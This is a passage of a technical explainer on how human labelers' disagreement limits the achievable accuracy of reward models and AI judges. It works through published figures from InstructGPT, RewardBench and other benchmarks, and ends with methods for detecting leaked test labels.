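With only two possible answers, labelers who are both wrong also agree. Under the same assumption, that happens with probability at least (1 − t)², so p ≥ t² + (1 − t)² and

t ≤ (1 + √(2p − 1))/2

This assumption lowers the limit to 83.9 percent, the same as the highest possible single-label ceiling. It holds if labelers are independent draws from one pool. In the example with shared mistakes, labelers are right 77.1 percent of the time, which is within the limit. But p sets no lower limit on labelers' accuracy, because they can agree perfectly and always be wrong.

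When there are only two possible answers, a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the labelers' combined label if the model is right on at least half of the pairs where that label is wrong. A model that copies the majority is wrong on all of those pairs. In the same example, it matches a very large panel's vote 100 percent of the time but is right on only 90 percent of pairs.

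Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on images with known answers. Ten people labeled 100 images for each of two tasks, naming the most common color or the most common shape. On the shape task, they were right 54.2 percent of the time overall and 58.6 percent when another annotator was right, as the first assumption requires. On shape images where a human label was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 57.9 percent of the time and the stronger one 89.5 percent, so the second assumption held too.

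These models had learned from computer-generated images whose contents were known, so they could not have picked up people's mistakes. A reward model learns from people's labels, which makes the second assumption much less safe. The same concern applies to a result on a language task in which people and models judge whether one sentence follows from another. One model matched the combined human label 91.9 percent of the time, while the estimated limit for an average annotator was 87.9 percent. Xu and colleagues calculated over 99.9 percent confidence that the model was superhuman, but that figure accounts only for sampling error and depends on both assumptions being true. They recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of verified answers.

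### Noise to remove or information to keep?

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting labels. Developers who take a majority vote or drop disputed pairs treat dissent as noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully for removing some of the disagreement. They cite decades of research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random replies when asked the same political question months apart. A reward model personalized to such a person would fit noise, so Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check for consistency before they combine labels or model individuals.

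In two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency pushes ratings in a particular direction instead of canceling out. But less consistent annotators may also hold different views, in which case filtering them out excludes their views as well as removing noise.

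Ghafouri and colleagues don't want to discard all variation. Someone who prefers response A three quarters of the time has a weak preference that a model could reasonably learn. They also note that consistency checks miss some problems. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both would pass a retest, and they would need clearer instructions rather than separate reward models.

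Gordon and colleagues put more weight on keeping dissent, as do Zhang and colleagues. Gordon and colleagues object to deleting disputed items from a test because the people who will use the model still hold the deleted opinions. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels learn to strongly favor one response even where people are divided. However, Zhang and colleagues propose removing disputed pairs from general tests of language models, since tests that include them can penalize a reasonable response, such as asking the user to clarify a vague request.

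Dropping the disputed 54 percent of pairs raises p and the accuracy ceiling from 73 to 100 percent in both the two-group and coin-toss datasets. In the coin-toss dataset, this removes only pairs on which nobody has a settled view. In the two-group dataset, it hides that half of users will dislike the model's choice on most of the pairs it scores. If each person judges only one pair, the labels in the two datasets look identical. Asking people to judge the same pair twice would distinguish them, because the retest rate would be 73 percent in the coin-toss dataset and 100 percent in the two-group dataset.

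## How should a published accuracy be compared with its ceiling?

It makes sense to compare a published accuracy with a ceiling only if both are for the same kind of test label, the same people and the same pairs. If they are, the agreement rate p gives a range for the ceiling, so the model's distance from the ceiling is also a range, often a wide one. One 2026 paper calls an agreement rate of 71.4 percent a practical upper bound on accuracy, but the ceiling could be anywhere from 71.4 to 92.1 percent.

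The comparison takes four steps:

1. Find out what a correct answer has to match. It could be one person's label, a majority vote, an AI judge's verdict or a verified fact.
2. Check that p and the accuracy come from the same labeler pool and the same pairs, after the same filtering.
3. Calculate the range. With d = √(2p − 1), the ceiling is between p and (1 + d)/2 for one person's label, and between p and 1/2 + (3d − d³)/4 for a vote of three.
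4. Add the sampling error. An accuracy of a on n independent test pairs has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), and p has a standard error of its own.

### Experts comparing research reports

The 71.4 percent figure comes from Lv and colleagues, who trained a language model to write a scoring rubric for each research question. A second language model scores two reports on every rubric item, and the report with the higher weighted average is the predicted winner. With the best rubric generator, the predicted winner matched the experts' choice on 65.68 percent of test pairs. Lv and colleagues conclude that this generator closes most of the gap to the 71.4 percent bound, and that the remaining error comes largely from ambiguous pairs rather than limited model capacity.

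The test label here is a majority vote. At least three experts from a group of 16 judged each pair, and each had to choose one report, with no option to call a tie. With two possible answers, the formula for a vote of three applies:

- d = √(2 × 0.714 − 1) ≈ 0.654
- highest possible ceiling = 1/2 + (3 × 0.654 − 0.654³)/4 ≈ 0.921

So 71.4 percent is the lowest value the ceiling can take, and it applies only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

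The agreement rate and the accuracy cover similar pairs. The agreement rate covers all 5,651 pairs, and the test set is about a tenth of them, with a similar mix of topics. However, experts judged some low-confidence pairs again, and Lv and colleagues discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth vote. It is unclear whether the agreement rate includes labels that this process later replaced. If it does, the ceiling for the final labels is probably a little higher.

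The published unanimity rate also provides a check on p. When three people each choose between two answers, the unanimity rate must be (3p − 1)/2, which is 57.1 percent here. Lv and colleagues report 57.8 percent, which would require p to be 71.9 percent. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the formula holds exactly for any set of pairs with three votes each. Extra votes on some pairs or a different way of averaging could explain it. The difference amounts to about 40 pairs and would raise the top of the range only from 92.1 to 92.4 percent.

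Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers, is 0.428. This equals 2 × 0.714 − 1, so it matches the lower figure. The 95 percent confidence interval for kappa, 0.412 to 0.444, puts p between 70.6 and 72.2 percent and the top of the ceiling's range between 91.5 and 92.6 percent.

The model's accuracy is less certain than p. On about 565 test pairs, 65.68 percent has a standard error of 2.0 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 70 percent. Even the top of that interval is below the lowest possible ceiling. The model therefore has room to improve, but how much depends on where the ceiling is:

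| | Ceiling of 71.4% | Ceiling of 92.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance from chance to the ceiling covered | 73% | 37% |
| Unavoidable error, in points | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| Error a better model could remove, in points | 5.7 | 26.4 |

The claims that the model has closed most of the gap and that ambiguous pairs cause most of the error both hold near the left-hand column and fail near the right-hand one. We can't tell from the published agreement figures whether either claim is true.

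A fairer human benchmark is how often another expert would match the vote of three. By the formula used earlier for the summarization panels, that is between 71.4 and 77.5 percent. The rubric generator scores below this range, so it probably predicts the experts' verdict less well than one more expert would. (The benchmark leaves out each voter's own vote, unlike the ceiling proposed in *TASTE*.)

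Lv and colleagues could narrow the ceiling's range by reporting accuracy separately for 3–0 and 2–1 votes. The best possible model matches between 87.5 and 99.1 percent of the unanimous votes and between 50 and 82.7 percent of the split ones. At the low end, every 2–1 vote is a coin toss, so no model can be expected to match more than half of them. A model with 65.7 percent accuracy overall would then have to match about 77 percent of unanimous votes, about 10 points less than the best possible model. If the model matched well over half of the 2–1 votes, that result would rule out the low end.

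Each topic also needs its own ceiling range. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. With balanced answers, that puts the ceiling between 75.2 and 94.3 percent for law and between 67.4 and 89.1 percent for the arts. A model that scores 70 percent on both topics therefore has at least 5 points left to gain on law but may already have reached its ceiling on the arts.

### InstructGPT

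The InstructGPT reward model predicts one person's label, so its ceiling is between 72.6 and 83.6 percent, as calculated earlier. Ouyang and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±1.5 points in the agreement rate, which puts the upper figure between 82.5 and 84.7 percent.

The published accuracy of 69.6 percent, measured on labelers left out of training, is better to compare with the ceiling than the 72.4 percent measured on the training labelers. The ceiling assumes that the model knows nothing about the particular labeler, but a model may learn some habits of the people whose labels it trained on. On the left-out group, the reward models were between 3 and 14 points below the ceiling. Even the 72.4 percent figure could be 11 points below it.

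The paper uses "held-out" for two different groups, so these numbers are easy to pair wrongly. The 69.6 percent accuracy is for a held-out fifth of the original labelers, while the 77.3 percent agreement rate is for the second, separately hired set. Combining the two would give a ceiling of at least 77.3 percent and a shortfall of at least 7.7 points, but the accuracy and the ceiling would describe different people.

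### Dropping ties and weak preferences

Researchers often remove pairs for which labelers reported a tie or only a slight preference. This raises both agreement and accuracy, so comparing the two is misleading if only one comes from the filtered data.

Suppose people split evenly on 20 percent of pairs and agree with each other 80 percent of the time on the rest. Over all pairs,

p = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

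Removing the even splits raises p to 0.80. A model with 78 percent accuracy on the remaining pairs would get 72.4 percent on the full set. It trails human agreement by 2 points on the filtered pairs and by 1.6 on the full set. But someone who compared its filtered accuracy of 78 percent with the unfiltered agreement of 74 percent would conclude that it had exceeded human agreement.

If a test keeps only pairs on which two labelers agreed, measuring agreement with the same votes will always give 100 percent. That doesn't make a perfect score achievable. If p was 73 percent before filtering, for example, the ceiling calculated earlier for discarded ties is at most 96.5 percent. Measuring p on the filtered pairs requires new labels.

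The fewer tied pairs are removed from a test set, the less their removal can change the measured accuracy. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models using written human critiques, drops 10 ties from one test set of 636 examples. Counting those ties as half right instead would change an accuracy score by less than 1 percentage point.

*DualEval* also drops ties when it tests a reward model against votes from chatbot users. Besides the coding and math results already described, the model matched 71.5 percent of 200 votes on specialist questions and 74.2 percent of 376 votes on everyday ones. Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The paper reports no agreement rate for these votes, so we can't compare the model's accuracy with a ceiling.

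The formula can still be used in reverse to give some idea of how consistent the votes are, even though nobody voted twice. Matching 87.5 percent of math votes implies that two users would agree on such pairs at least 78 percent of the time, or at least 70 percent if the model's true accuracy is two standard errors lower.

*DualEval* makes a second comparison, between two percentages that don't have the same ceiling. Its statistical model of which chatbot gives the better answer agrees with 68 to 81 percent of decisive comparisons, which the paper describes as comparable to the reward model's agreement with people. But the labels in those comparisons come from the reward model's own scores, after the closest pairs have been removed. Disagreement among people doesn't limit how often the statistical model can match a fixed set of scores.

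### Agreement after discussion

Some projects have labelers discuss their disagreements, then report the higher agreement rate that results. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three PhD-level annotators rank research reports independently. Their initial agreement was 63 percent. It rose to about 85 percent after they discussed their disagreements, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved.

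The 85 percent figure can't be used as p, because the formulas require independent labels. Discussion may correct an oversight, such as a missed section of a report, but it may also lead one person to defer to another. Neither effect changes how often a new reader who wasn't in the discussion will agree with the result. If p for individual readers is 63 percent, the ceiling on accuracy in predicting one new reader's choice is at most 75.5 percent, whatever the annotators decide together.

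Labels reached by discussion can have a meaningful agreement rate if two separate panels discuss the same pairs and their conclusions are compared. Each panel then counts as one labeler. If the panels agreed on 85 percent of pairs, the ceiling on accuracy measured against one panel's verdicts would be between 85 and 91.8 percent. Agreement within a single panel doesn't establish this range.

The initial rate of 63 percent doesn't give a usable ceiling for *DeepResearch RewardBench* either. For a vote of three, the formula would put the ceiling between 63 and 84.9 percent, but GPT-4.1 scored 91.87 percent on the benchmark's 160 pairs, with a standard error of 2.2 points. AI judges first scored the reports against detailed rubrics, and the annotators then checked the resulting order, so the labels aren't votes. The annotators also ranked sets of three and four reports, which are harder to agree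 on than pairs. Two people ranking three reports at random would give the same order only a sixth of the time.

The ceiling is therefore unknown, and it depends partly on how predictable the AI judges are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge might do well on labels that other AI judges produced, but answer that people checked every label and that neither of the two main labeling models was tested. However, GPT-4.1 had helped score some of the reports at an early stage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall average, is from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the labeling models. Either link could raise a model's score without making that model better at predicting what people prefer.

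### Benchmarks with verified answers

Human disagreement sets no ceiling if the test label is a verified fact. The first *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, pairs each good response with one that is worse for a factual or otherwise clear reason. It states that a good reward model should choose correctly 100 percent of the time. The prompt and responses determine the right answer, so the model does not have to predict an unknown labeler's preference. Only mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 98 percent.

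Liu and colleagues report that most recent models have come close to the maximum on the first *RewardBench*. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), is harder, partly because random guessing among its four responses gets 25 percent instead of 50. *VERA* (2026), a paper on training AI judges, listed these published scores in October 2026:

| Category | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
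| Overall | 64.9% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| Factuality | 56.8% | 82.7% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 33.1% | 41.9% | 61.9% |
| Math | 62.3% | 74.9% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 86.2% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 72.9% | 86.2% | 80.5% |

The table shows that the shortfall from 100 percent varies greatly by subject. GPT-4o gets 86.2 percent on safety but only 33.1 percent on precise instructions, which is not far above chance. Differences in taste among labelers can't explain that low score, because someone can check whether a response followed a precise instruction. The table doesn't show how close the best current models come to 100 percent, because it includes none of the strongest models of late 2026.

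The overall score also includes a sixth category, in which a prompt has several correct answers. *RewardBench 2* scores it partly on whether the model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right answers. *VERA* scores the category differently and warns against comparing its averages with published ones, while *EnGRICH* leaves the category out. Without it, GPT-4o's average would fall from 64.9 to 62.3 percent.

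Four-way accuracy gives only a range for accuracy on pairs. Suppose a model scores each response and ranks the correct one first on 75 percent of prompts. On those prompts, the correct response beats all three wrong ones. On the rest, it beats at most two. The model's accuracy on pairs could be anywhere from 75 to 91.7 percent.

*VerifyBench* (2025) avoids this conversion because each of its questions has one correct and one incorrect answer. Reward models that judged without a reference answer scored below 80 percent. If the answer key is reliable, almost all of the gap to 100 percent is error that a better model could remove. The same score when predicting one person's preferences might be close to the best possible.

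LMArena's 2024 paper *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* tested the same models on chatbot users' votes and on responses with verified answers. With one set of instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 67.3 percent of votes on hard prompts and averaged 68 percent on verified answers. Its verified-answer scores ranged from 54 percent on one coding test to 86 percent on math. The model could still gain 32 points on average on verified answers, but probably far fewer on the votes, where the ceiling is unknown.

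Response length helps predict which answer users choose, but not which answer is correct. A baseline that favors longer responses got 59.8 percent on the hard-prompt votes but only 46 percent on verified answers.

Nor does a high score on one kind of test guarantee a high score on the other. *Diffusion Reward Models* lists scores for older reward models on both *RewardBench 2* and the LMArena votes. Three of them come in opposite orders:

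| Reward model | *RewardBench 2* | Users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 53.4% | 62.1% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5% | 62.8% |

Training on preferences can also reduce accuracy on questions with verified answers. *VERA* further trained an AI judge with 8 billion parameters on chatbot users' preferences and another AI judge's decisions. The judge's safety accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 81.4 to 50.4 percent. The answer key hadn't changed, so the whole drop came from the change in the model.

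### When a score exceeds the ceiling

A score above the top of the range can come from luck on a small test, a mismatched agreement rate or knowledge of the labelers. If none of these explains the score, the test labels may have leaked into the model's training data.

Leakage doesn't always push a score above the ceiling. Suppose p is 73 percent, the test uses one person's label per pair, and a model with no leaked data would be 72 percent accurate. If it has memorized the labels for a fraction f of the test pairs, its accuracy is

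f + 0.72(1 − f)

The model's score exceeds the highest possible ceiling, 83.9 percent, only if f, the fraction of labels it has memorized, is more than about 42 percent. If it had memorized a fifth of the labels, it would score 77.6 percent, which would look unremarkable.

A second label on each test pair gives a more sensitive check. Consider only the pairs on which the new labeler disagrees with the original one. If the labels are independent draws from the same pool, nothing about the pair shows which of the two came first. A model with no leaked labels should therefore side with the original labeler half the time, however accurate it is. A model that has memorized a fifth of the labels sides with the original labeler 60 percent of the time:

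0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

On 1,000 test pairs with p = 0.73, about 270 would have conflicting labels. The standard error on those pairs would be 3 points, so a model that sided with the original labelers 60 percent of the time would be clearly distinguishable from one that did so 50 percent of the time. The higher rate could come from memorized labels or from having learned the original labelers' tastes.

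*DualEval* looks for leaks without extra labels. It estimates the ability of each of 18 language models and the difficulty of each question, then flags answers that are much better than those estimates predict. For example, the lowest-ranked model correctly answered a specialist medical question despite an estimated 3 percent chance of doing so. The paper treats such cases as leads to investigate, because a model can also guess correctly on a multiple-choice question.

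To test the method, the researchers changed some wrong answers to right ones and checked whether it could find them. With estimates made from the original data, it ranked an altered answer above an unaltered one more than 99.5 percent of the time. It did less well with only the altered data, because the false successes distorted its estimates of the models' abilities. An evaluator who suspects a leak therefore benefits from an older set of results known to be clean.

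*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) uses new prompts collected from people, whereas most comparable benchmarks reuse prompts from existing tests. A model is therefore less likely to have seen the prompts before the benchmark came out, but developers can still train on them afterwards.
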